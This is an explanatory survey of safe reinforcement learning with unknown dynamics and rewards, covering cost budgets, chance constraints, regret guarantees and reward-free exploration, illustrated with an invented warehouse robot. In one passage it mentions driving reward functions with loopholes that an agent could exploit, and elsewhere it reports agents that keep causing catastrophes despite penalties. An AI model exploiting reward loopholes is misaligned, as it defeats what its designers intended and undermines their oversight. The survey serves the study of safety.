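# Safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics and the reward are both unknown

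## The problem, and what must be given before learning can be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over time it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that the agent cause no serious harm, which is hardest to ensure while the agent is still learning. An agent that learns by trial and error has to drive off a cliff to learn that doing so is dangerous. In a simulator the fall may not matter, but in the real world it can injure people, as Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*.

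One catastrophe is not always enough to teach an agent to avoid the next. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari video games and defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without a human overseer, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes per game. The researchers also tried penalizing every catastrophe, and in two of the games the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer but did not stop. In Pong, they continued because the agent kept forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another from time to time to relearn it.

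### The basic vocabulary

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a *state* and takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy* $\pi$ says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state through a fixed number $H$ of steps, and the states and actions along the way form a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Since chance enters through both the dynamics and the policy, one compares policies by their expected return:

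$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

A separate number, the *cost*, measures harm and adds up over an episode in the same way as the reward. The *budget* is the largest expected total cost per episode that the people in charge allow.

During *training*, the policy changes as the agent learns. *Deployment* begins after training and testing, when one policy, the deployed policy, goes into use. A poor return during training is tolerable, but *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the budget during training too, in every episode.

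The example throughout is a warehouse robot, with invented numbers. It carries crates between shelves in aisles where people also walk, and an episode is one delivery. The state covers its position, speed, load and sensor readings. An episode has cost 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected cost is its probability of a collision. The budget is 0.10. The operators already have a slow, cautious policy with an expected cost of 0.04. A *baseline policy* is one like this, which people know in advance satisfies the safety requirement, even if it performs poorly. Its safety margin is the distance between its expected cost and the budget, here 0.06.

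### Three things the agent may not know

The robot's builders may not know the dynamics, for instance how much further a full load slides on a wet floor. They may also have no formula for the reward, or be unable to list the unsafe states. Not knowing the dynamics is different from not knowing which states are unsafe. A robot can have a perfect definition of a collision and still not know which turn leads to one, because it doesn't know the dynamics. If it doesn't know which states are unsafe, it can't recognize an unsafe state even when it is in one or has a recording of one.

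Outside games, tasks often come without a reward function. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of driving, where people weigh safety, comfort and efficiency together. He cites a study of published reward functions for autonomous driving, many of which failed basic consistency checks. Some left out important attributes, and some had loopholes that an agent could exploit. He also argues for keeping safety separate from the reward, because a passenger usually wants the car to arrive as quickly as possible while driving safely, and does not want it to trade safety against speed.

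*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the case where the dynamics, the reward and the unsafe states are all unknown. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues note that work on safe exploration typically starts from a known reward function and known constraints, which leaves only the dynamics to learn. Wendl and colleagues take this approach. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022), the agent has the cost function from the start but receives the reward only after exploration ends. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the agent instead knows exactly where each action leads and must discover which states are safe.

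Research on learning rewards from people has a different gap. The usual method asks a person to judge what the agent has actually done, so the agent has to enter an unsafe state before anyone can label it unsafe, as Leike and Reddy (2019) point out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*. Two other lines of work assume nearly everything is unknown and use human input differently. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer the constraints from recordings of safe behaviour. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do.

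| Family of methods | Dynamics | Reward | Unsafe states or cost | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning from judgements of real behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown until visited | A person who judges |
| Exploration with a baseline policy, reward withheld (Huang and colleagues) | Unknown | Revealed after exploration | Known cost function | A baseline policy with a safety margin |
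| Learning a task with a baseline policy (Wendl and colleagues) | Unknown | Known | Known cost function | A baseline policy, smooth dynamics |
| Exploration outwards from safe states (Turchetta and colleagues) | Known | Not used | Unknown | Safe starting states, a smooth safety function |
| Human blocking of actions (Saunders and colleagues) | Unknown | Supplied by the environment | Unknown | A person who sees danger coming |
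| Constraints from demonstrations (Lindner and colleagues) | Unknown | Demonstrators' rewards unknown | Unknown | Recorded safe behaviour |
| Judgements of imagined behaviour (Reddy and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Recorded trajectories, a person who judges |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | Unknown | Never observed | Unknown | A mentor, similarity between states |

### Why something must be given

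Every row has an entry in its last column because no learning algorithm can guarantee safety without some prior information. Consider a robot that must go through one of two doors. In environment A, an open lift shaft lies behind the left door; in environment B, it lies behind the right door. The robot observes the same things in both environments before its first move, so any learning algorithm takes the left door with the same probability $p$ in both. The robot then falls with probability $p$ in A and $1-p$ in B. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no algorithm can keep the robot within a budget of 0.10 in both environments. With $k$ doors of which only one is harmless, the same reasoning puts the worst case at $1-1/k$ or more. These bounds hold for any algorithm, however much computing power it has.

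The robot can avoid the shaft by standing still if its builders know that standing still is harmless, but they have then supplied prior knowledge in the form of a very poor baseline policy. The robot still faces a dilemma if an untried door could lead to all the useful work in one environment and to the shaft in another. It cannot tell the two environments apart before opening the door, so it must either forgo the work in the first or open the door to the shaft in the second. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Huang and colleagues state that, in their setting, an agent with no information about the system cannot explore with a high-probability guarantee of staying within the constraint.

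A similar limit applies in the long run. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent can never stop exploring, since some neglected course of action might be the best one. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning permanently unable to bring about its own destruction. This definition of optimality is also weaker than it sounds. It compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a bad situation counts as optimal once it does as well as it can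 from there.

The theorem depends on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. The builders of a warehouse robot can drop that requirement because they need good behaviour in only one warehouse, which they already know something about.

### What can be given

Much of learning theory avoids the argument by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because it can get from every state to every other or because someone resets it after each episode. This assumption is weak for a robot among people, because resetting the robot does not undo an injury to someone it hit. The alternatives are prior knowledge and outside help.

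Theoretical work based on cost budgets usually assumes a baseline policy. Huang and colleagues require one with a safety margin, which makes exploration possible. Suppose the warehouse robot follows its baseline policy except at one step in the episode, where it takes a random action with probability 0.06. Its collision probability then rises by at most 0.06 and stays within the budget, however bad the random action is. Controllers already in use and policies that imitate experts can serve as baselines. Wendl and colleagues build theirs from old data or a simulator, and require it to be safe under all dynamics consistent with this prior knowledge. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) object in a short survey of robot learning, *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, that a baseline policy can be hard to obtain in practice and that a weak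 one can severely limit what the robot later learns. A false assumption about the baseline's safety is worse. If the baseline actually collides in 12 deliveries out of 100, the robot exceeds its budget even when it follows the algorithm exactly.

Smoothness lets the agent draw conclusions about places it has not visited. Turchetta and colleagues give each state $s$ a safety value $r(s)$, which must stay above a threshold $h$, and assume that this value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$. A state $s$ then counts as safe if some state $s'$ already in the safe region satisfies

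$$r(s') - \epsilon - L\,d(s,s') > h,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for measurement error. With $h=0$, $L=1$ per metre and a measured value of 3 accurate to within 0.5, everything less than 2.5 metres away passes. The agent still needs at least one safe state to begin from. Smoothness also depends on what one measures. The floor of a loading dock is perfectly firm right up to the edge, so firmness gives no warning of the drop, whereas distance to the edge shrinks steadily and does. Wendl and colleagues make a related assumption about the dynamics: similar states and actions must lead to similar results, with a known bound on how fast the results can change.

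Recorded safe behaviour can replace a written constraint. Lindner and colleagues use safe demonstrations to construct a set of provably safe policies, even if the demonstrators performed their tasks badly. The demonstrations must be safe, though, and they provide information only about the kinds of behaviour that someone chose to record.

A person who recognises danger is a more flexible resource. Rahtz and colleagues require only that a person can tell when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading for one. To block a real action, the person must also react in time, so Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down and chose catastrophes that a player can still avert at the last moment. But in Pong, the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and when a robot takes a corner too fast, it may be too late to save it by the time anyone notices.

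Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent with a mentor must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor never errs and gives advice that carries over to similar situations. The agent can become self-sufficient only if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

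Finally, the robot may be given an oracle, a separate system that classifies each action as safe or unsafe. The robot can then exclude unsafe actions or replace them with safe ones. This is convenient where engineers can write the check, as with a speed limit near people. Saunders and colleagues doubt that hand-written checks can cover complex settings with many kinds of accident, and an oracle that looks several steps ahead needs a model of the dynamics, which the robot is supposed to learn.

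### Traps and the way back

Some states do harm only by being impossible to leave. A robot that rolls down a ramp too steep to climb has hit nobody, but its exploration is over. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made such traps the centre of their definition of safety. Most exploration algorithms of the time relied on *ergodicity*, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced it with a requirement on the agent. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that then brings the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$:

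$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\right] \ge \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about which dynamics $P$ are true, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 otherwise. A larger $\delta$ makes the requirement stricter.

Three simple definitions of safety fail. The first forbids unsafe states and actions, but the same action in the same state can be part of one policy that gets the agent home and another that ends in a trap, so safety is a property of policies. The second requires that a way home exist under each possible version of the dynamics. This is not enough if the way home follows the upper path in one version and the lower path in another, and the agent cannot tell which version is right. The third averages the possible dynamics and plans with the average. If a door on the way home is either always open or always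 locked, with equal probability, the average is a door that opens on half of all attempts. An agent that keeps pushing would always get through that door, but its actual probability of getting home is one half.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact general method for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average dynamics $p$ but subtract a penalty wherever the possible dynamics disagree:

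$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

For the door, this comes to $-\tfrac12$ per attempt. The value $v$ of pushing until the door opens satisfies $v = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 v$, so $v = 0$, whereas the plain average gives 1 and the true value is $\tfrac12$. The penalised figure never overstates the chance of return, but relying on it can rule out trips that would have been safe.

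They tested the method in simulation on a map of 2 by 1 kilometres of Martian terrain, over 15,000 steps, and measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed. Without the safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the requirement, it scored 7,680 at $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. When it used the averaged dynamics without the penalty, it did as badly as with no safety requirement. Safety can therefore make exploration more productive where traps are common, but each tightening from 0.70 to 0.98 reduced what the rover learned, and at 1.0 it could not explore safely at all. The rover also had a good deal of prior knowledge from height measurements taken from orbit.

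Requiring that the agent be able to return does not prevent every harm, since a robot that has hit someone may still be able to return. Turchetta and colleagues therefore let the agent enter a state only if the state itself is safe, the agent can reach it safely, and the agent can return from it safely.

### The order of the work

The builders of the warehouse robot have a baseline policy and people who can tell a good delivery from a bad or dangerous one, but they don't know the dynamics or the reward function. They must first turn "no serious harm" into a requirement they can check. They then collect data within the budget and fit a *dynamics model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. They can use it to show people imagined deliveries and train a *reward model*, which predicts how good a person would judge a delivery to be. People can also teach the robot constraints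 that nobody has written down. The builders train a policy on these learned models, let it continue learning in the real warehouse with the baseline policy or a person to fall back on, and finally choose which policy to deploy. Errors in one step can carry into later ones. If the exploration data contain no wet floors, the imagined deliveries will probably contain no realistic skids, and the people judging them will have no chance to mark a skid as dangerous.

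## Stating the safety requirement

"No serious harm" is too vague for an algorithm to aim at or for anyone to check. The builders of the warehouse robot can make it precise in four common ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, set a budget for the expected cost, limit the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state, or ban certain states outright.

### A penalty inside the reward

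With a penalty, the agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, but someone has to choose $\lambda$. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly.

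Suppose the warehouse robot can either take a short cut through a busy aisle, where it collides with probability 0.20, or stay in its bay, where it earns nothing and never collides. The builders set the fine at 30, so the short cut brings an expected fine of 6. If a delivery earns 10, the short cut is worth $10 - 6 = 4$, so the robot always takes it, and its expected cost is twice the budget of 0.10. If a delivery earns 5, the short cut is worth $-1$ and the robot never leaves its bay. Adjusting the fine doesn't solve the problem, because when a delivery earns 10, the robot always drives if the fine is below 50 and never drives if it is above 50, although the budget would let it make half the deliveries.

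Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) reported a similar jump in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned a high reward but left the safe region very often, while with a coefficient of 5 it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

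Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce a required level of safety. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns. Choosing a penalty is harder when the reward is unknown, because the designer would have to set it before knowing how large the rewards are.

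Trial and error can find a workable penalty, but it can take several training runs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a task that required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that used the constraint directly needed one. On a real robot, every run with too small a penalty would also be dangerous. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability, because raising a budget visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas someone can pass off lowering a penalty as routine tuning. They still consider penalties appropriate for soft preferences, such as quiet driving.

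### An expected-cost budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the cost separate from the reward. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, the dynamics $P$, the episode length $H$, a distribution $\rho$ of starting states, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c \ge 0$ and a budget $d$. The task is to find a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,P,\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d .$$

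Here $V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected return and $V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected cost. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost function and budget. A *violation* occurs when the agent runs a policy with $V_c^{\pi} > d$. An *accident* is a single harmful event, such as a collision. Accidents can happen without a violation, and a policy that violates the budget can still complete many deliveries without an accident.

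The budget has the same unit as the harm, so the builders can set it at 0.10 before they know the reward, and its meaning doesn't depend on the reward. An algorithm can then adjust the fine during training until the policy meets the budget, which is the idea behind Lagrangian training. Ray and colleagues also argue that a threshold suits safety because, beyond some point, reducing the harm further brings no useful gain.

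Critics object that people can misspecify a cost function just as they can a reward function, so constraints only shift the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent either function by the same methods. They also expect cost functions to transfer between tasks better than reward functions, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

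The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same situation, is always optimal. Now let the warehouse robot choose between its baseline policy, which has an expected cost of 0.04 and earns 4, and the short cut, which has an expected cost of 0.20 and earns 10. If it takes the short cut with probability $q$, it stays within the budget as long as

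$$0.04(1-q) + 0.20\,q \le 0.10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q \le 0.375 .$$

At $q = 0.375$ the randomized policy earns 6.25 per delivery on average, while the best deterministic choice within the budget earns 4. In any finite CMDP with a single constraint, some random mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses this classical result to plan the defence of computer networks.

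Randomisation also explains why even the right fine can fail, a problem *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the "scalarization fallacy". At a fine of 37.5, the baseline policy and the short cut are both worth 2.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer the correct mixture to always taking the short cut.

Many people would not want a machine to make decisions randomly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that people in medicine often prefer a deterministic policy even if it performs somewhat worse. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost budget is NP-hard, but the 2024 paper gives an efficient way to approximate it arbitrarily closely.

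### What the budget permits

If the robot trains for 10,000 episodes and every policy it runs has an expected cost of exactly 0.10, it will collide about 1,000 times without violating the constraint. Even the baseline policy would cause about 400 collisions. If the operators can accept only one expected collision in all of training, the budget has to be 0.0001 per episode, and the baseline policy's expected cost is 400 times that. The builders should multiply any proposed budget by the number of episodes before accepting it.

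When costs vary in size, the average can also hide rare disasters. If a damaged crate cost 1 and an injury 100, a budget of 0.10 would permit either 100 damaged crates or one injury per 1,000 deliveries. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The same budget would allow a cost of 100 in up to a quarter of episodes.

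Tetteh and Fleming propose a stricter test, in which the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes must stay within the budget. This average is a form of *conditional value at risk*. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget in their overall average, so a test of average cost would have rejected them too. The exception was a policy whose average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but whose worst episodes averaged 139. Its reward was also only about a ninth of what the best algorithms achieved on the same task.

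In the navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods that tighten the constraint, but the return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the budget. On two simulated running tasks with speed limits, however, several methods met the stricter test and kept a high return, including one that simply trained with a lower budget for expected cost. This is probably because a runner can often be both fast and safe in the same episode, while in the navigation tasks the safe episodes were rare or achieved little. The exact multiples are uncertain because each navigation result comes from only one to four training runs.

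An expected-cost budget suits minor, repairable harm that people are willing to add up, such as scuffed crates or wasted energy. It is the wrong requirement when a single accident is unacceptable, or when a few severe accidents matter more than their contribution to an average suggests. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses this by transforming each episode's total cost before averaging, so that the constraint can concentrate on the most costly episodes.

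### Limiting the probability of harm

A *chance constraint* limits how often a bad outcome may occur. If $\mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of unsafe states, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\rho,P,\pi}\left(s_h \in \mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\right) \le \delta .$$

A chance constraint limits the probability of any unsafe visit, whereas a budget can limit the expected number of visits. Suppose the robot enters a forbidden zone in 2% of its deliveries, but ten times in each of them. The expected number of visits is 0.20, while the probability of any visit is only 0.02. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected number is never smaller than the probability. A budget of $\delta$ on expected visits therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but may also rule out policies that satisfy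 the constraint. Many methods still use such a budget because expected visits add up step by step and are much easier to optimise.

Another kind of chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds its budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this version when the dynamics are unknown. Under this constraint, the policy needs a memory of the cost incurred so far. For example, a robot that has used most of its budget may have to take a longer route from a place where it could have taken a short cut with its full budget left.

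Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, optimise chance constraints directly. At each update, their algorithm uses trial episodes to estimate the probability of an accident and how changing the policy would affect it. It then moves the policy as far as possible towards better performance while keeping the estimated risk under control. They prove that, if the first policy is safe, then with high probability later policies exceed the risk limit by no more than a small error. This error shrinks as the number of trial episodes grows, down to a level set by any bias in the estimates.

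Such guarantees need a lot of data. Suppose the warehouse builders want the sampling error in the estimated collision probability to stay below 0.01, with a failure probability of 0.001 per update. One of the theorem's two conditions then requires about 134,000 deliveries for every update. The other grows with the number of parameters in the policy and can require far more. Only a simulator can supply that many episodes safely. Mestres and colleagues transferred their trained policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without colliding. The practical version of the algorithm did not meet all the theorem's assumptions, so the flights show that the method can work but don't confirm the guarantee.

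### Banning states outright

The strictest requirement, called an *almost-sure* constraint, is that the agent must stay out of the unsafe states, or keep its total cost within the budget, with probability 1. Applied to collisions, it would rule out even the robot's baseline policy, which collides in 4% of deliveries. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that when random disturbances affect the system, such certainty generally requires a further assumption, such as a known limit on their size. For the warehouse robot, this might be a limit on how suddenly a person can step into its path. An almost-sure constraint works best for things the robot controls itself, such as its speed near people.

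An almost-sure limit on total cost can be turned into a rule for single steps. Let the agent keep track of its remaining budget $b_h$, starting from $b_1 = d$:

$$b_{h+1} = b_h - c(s_h,a_h) .$$

Wachi and colleagues show that the total cost stays within $d$ exactly when every step satisfies $c(s_h,a_h) \le b_h$. But checking only the next step may not be enough, because an action within the remaining budget can lead to a state where every further action would exceed it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore estimates in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish the episode, and removes actions that would leave too little. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each step its own limit, based on the remaining budget, the time left and the current situation. To use such rules, the agent has to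 know an action's cost before taking it, and to look further ahead it also needs a model of the dynamics.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an agent gains nothing by randomising if a budget must hold at every moment of every possible run. But finding the best policy is NP-hard, and with two or more such budgets, so is finding any policy that satisfies them all. Fixed limits on single steps can be too strict. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone, which can briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery does not run flat.

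A fixed penalty is easier to defend for enforcing a ban than a budget, because the builders don't have to choose a penalty that produces an intermediate level of harm. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large enough penalty can give the same optimal policies as a ban. If the agent also receives a bonus for varying its actions, as in many modern algorithms, a large penalty can bring the risk as low as desired but not to zero. These results apply only to the optimal policy, not to accidents while the agent is learning it. The Atari agents that Saunders and colleagues trained kept causing catastrophes despite heavy penalties.

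### How to read a guarantee

Two algorithms can both come with a proof of safety and still expose people to very different risks. Much depends on whether the proof covers each episode or only an average over episodes. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$ of $K$. Many proofs bound the *weak regret* for the constraint, which adds up every difference from the budget, whether positive or negative. The *strong regret* counts only the violations:

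$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - d\right), \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\; V_c^{\pi_k} - d\right).$$

Suppose the robot alternates between policies with expected costs of 0.04 and 0.16. Each safe episode cancels a dangerous one, so the weak regret over 10,000 episodes is zero, although the robot violates its budget of 0.10 in 5,000 of them. The strong regret is $5{,}000 \times 0.06 = 300$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that this kind of cancellation happens in practice because common training methods oscillate around the best policy.

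The alternating robot still causes about 1,000 collisions, the same number as a robot that stays at 0.10 throughout, so an averaged guarantee limits total harm. This is one reason Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over all of training, though they concede that a wildly oscillating run can score the same as a steady one. But the averaged guarantee does not protect people in the aisle during a dangerous episode. It also gives no assurance about the last policy, which may have an expected cost of 0.16, depending on when training stops.

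Müller and colleagues damp the oscillations and prove that the strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average size of the violations thus tends to zero, but the robot may still exceed its budget, especially early on. Kitamura and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee that, with high probability, their algorithm never runs a policy that exceeds the budget, but they require a baseline policy with a safety margin. In the one-step version of their method, the agent follows this baseline until the error bound on its estimated safety falls to half the safety margin, which is 0.03 for the warehouse robot.

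Even a guarantee for every episode limits only the expected cost. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose between its policies with expected costs of 0.04 and 0.16, the combined policy has an expected cost of 0.10 and meets the budget in every episode. Yet the robot uses the more dangerous policy for about half of its deliveries, as the alternating robot does. Builders who object can require the policy chosen by each toss to meet the budget, or forbid randomisation.

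The phrase "with high probability" refers to a different source of chance from the risk of a collision in one delivery. It describes the whole training run, in which unlucky data may mislead the algorithm. Suppose a proof holds with probability 0.95. In the remaining 5% of runs it promises nothing, and in the worst case the robot might collide in every episode. The expected number of collisions over 10,000 episodes could then be as high as

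$$10{,}000 \times (0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 1) = 1{,}450 ,$$

which is nearly half as many again as the budget suggests. The guarantee can also weaken as training goes on. The bound that Mestres and colleagues prove loses the same amount of confidence with every update. With a failure probability of 0.001 per update, it holds with probability at least 0.90 after 100 updates but provides no assurance after 1,000.

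Safety proofs also differ in which policies they cover. Some apply throughout training, and others only to the policy that the algorithm eventually reaches. Wachi and colleagues list no proved safety guarantee of either kind for many popular deep-learning methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization. Some proofs cover only a policy drawn at random from all those used in training, which may not be the one the builders want to deploy. If training takes place in a simulator, a guarantee about training does not protect people in the warehouse unless the simulator's dynamics match the real ones closely enough. A guarantee about deployment can also fail if the floor, the loads or the foot traffic change after training.

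For the warehouse robot, a complete requirement could read as follows. With probability at least 0.95 over the whole training run, every policy the robot runs in the real warehouse, before and after deployment, has an expected cost of at most 0.10. In addition, the robot never drives faster than walking pace when its sensors detect a person within two metres.

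## Exploring safely before any reward is given

Once the requirement is written, the builders of the warehouse robot can start collecting data about the dynamics. They still have no reward function, which most exploration methods need to decide which places are worth visiting. Recordings of people steering the robot through safe deliveries would cover only what those people chose to do. A robot that explores by itself needs a way to find where data are lacking without a reward, and a way to check each policy before running it.

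### Data for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs a number of episodes and records states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. Someone gives it a reward function $r$, and it must compute from the recorded data a policy $\hat\pi_r$ that is nearly the best possible:

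$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\hat\pi_r} \le \epsilon .$$

This has to hold with high probability for every reward function at once, even one that somebody chooses after seeing the data. Designers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and an ordinary algorithm would need new data after each change. After reward-free exploration, a change requires only more computation. The same applies when a reward model improves because people have judged more deliveries.

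Jin and colleagues' algorithm goes through every state at every step of the episode. For each, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, uses an existing method to learn policies for getting there, and has the agent take a random action on arrival. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from all those learned and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. These counts give the estimated dynamics used for planning.

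The algorithm can ignore states that the agent is very unlikely to reach under any policy, because they hardly affect any policy's return. For example, in a toy warehouse with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per delivery and a target error of 0.1, it can ignore any state that no policy reaches with a probability above about one in 800,000.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the algorithm needs at most about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. If the agent knows the reward from the start, about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ is enough, so not knowing it multiplies the number of episodes needed by $S$, which is 100 in the toy warehouse. Roughly, an agent that knows the reward needs only one number for each action, the value of what follows, while an agent that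 doesn't know it needs the probabilities of all $S$ next states, since any of them may turn out to matter.

Later algorithms came closer to the lower bound. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) dropped the separate target states and had the agent reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues then improved the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. Their bonus shrinks as $1/n$ with the number $n$ of earlier visits, rather than as $1/\sqrt n$.

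Reward-free exploration of this kind is not safe. If one of the states is that a robot has just hit someone, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues will train a policy to reach that state as reliably as possible. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) showed that data from reward-free exploration are also enough for planning under constraints later. Its method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones, each with a different weighting of the quantities involved. But the constraints apply only to the final policy, and the agent ignores them while it explores.

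### Exploring within the budget

Huang and colleagues' SWEET algorithm keeps every exploration policy within the budget. It requires a known cost function and a baseline policy $\pi_0$ with a known safety margin $\kappa$.

In its version for a finite number of states, SWEET estimates the dynamics from counts, as above. It then calculates for each policy a number $U(\pi)$ that limits how wrong the estimated dynamics can be about that policy. Let $\hat V$ stand for values under the estimated dynamics and $V$ for the true ones. With high probability,

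$$\left|\hat V_u^{\pi} - V_u^{\pi}\right| \le U(\pi)$$

for every function $u$ whose total over an episode is at most 1. To get $U(\pi)$, SWEET gives each action in each state a bonus proportional to $1/n$, adds up the bonuses that the policy would collect under the estimated dynamics, and takes four times the square root. A policy that leads through unfamiliar places therefore has a large $U$.

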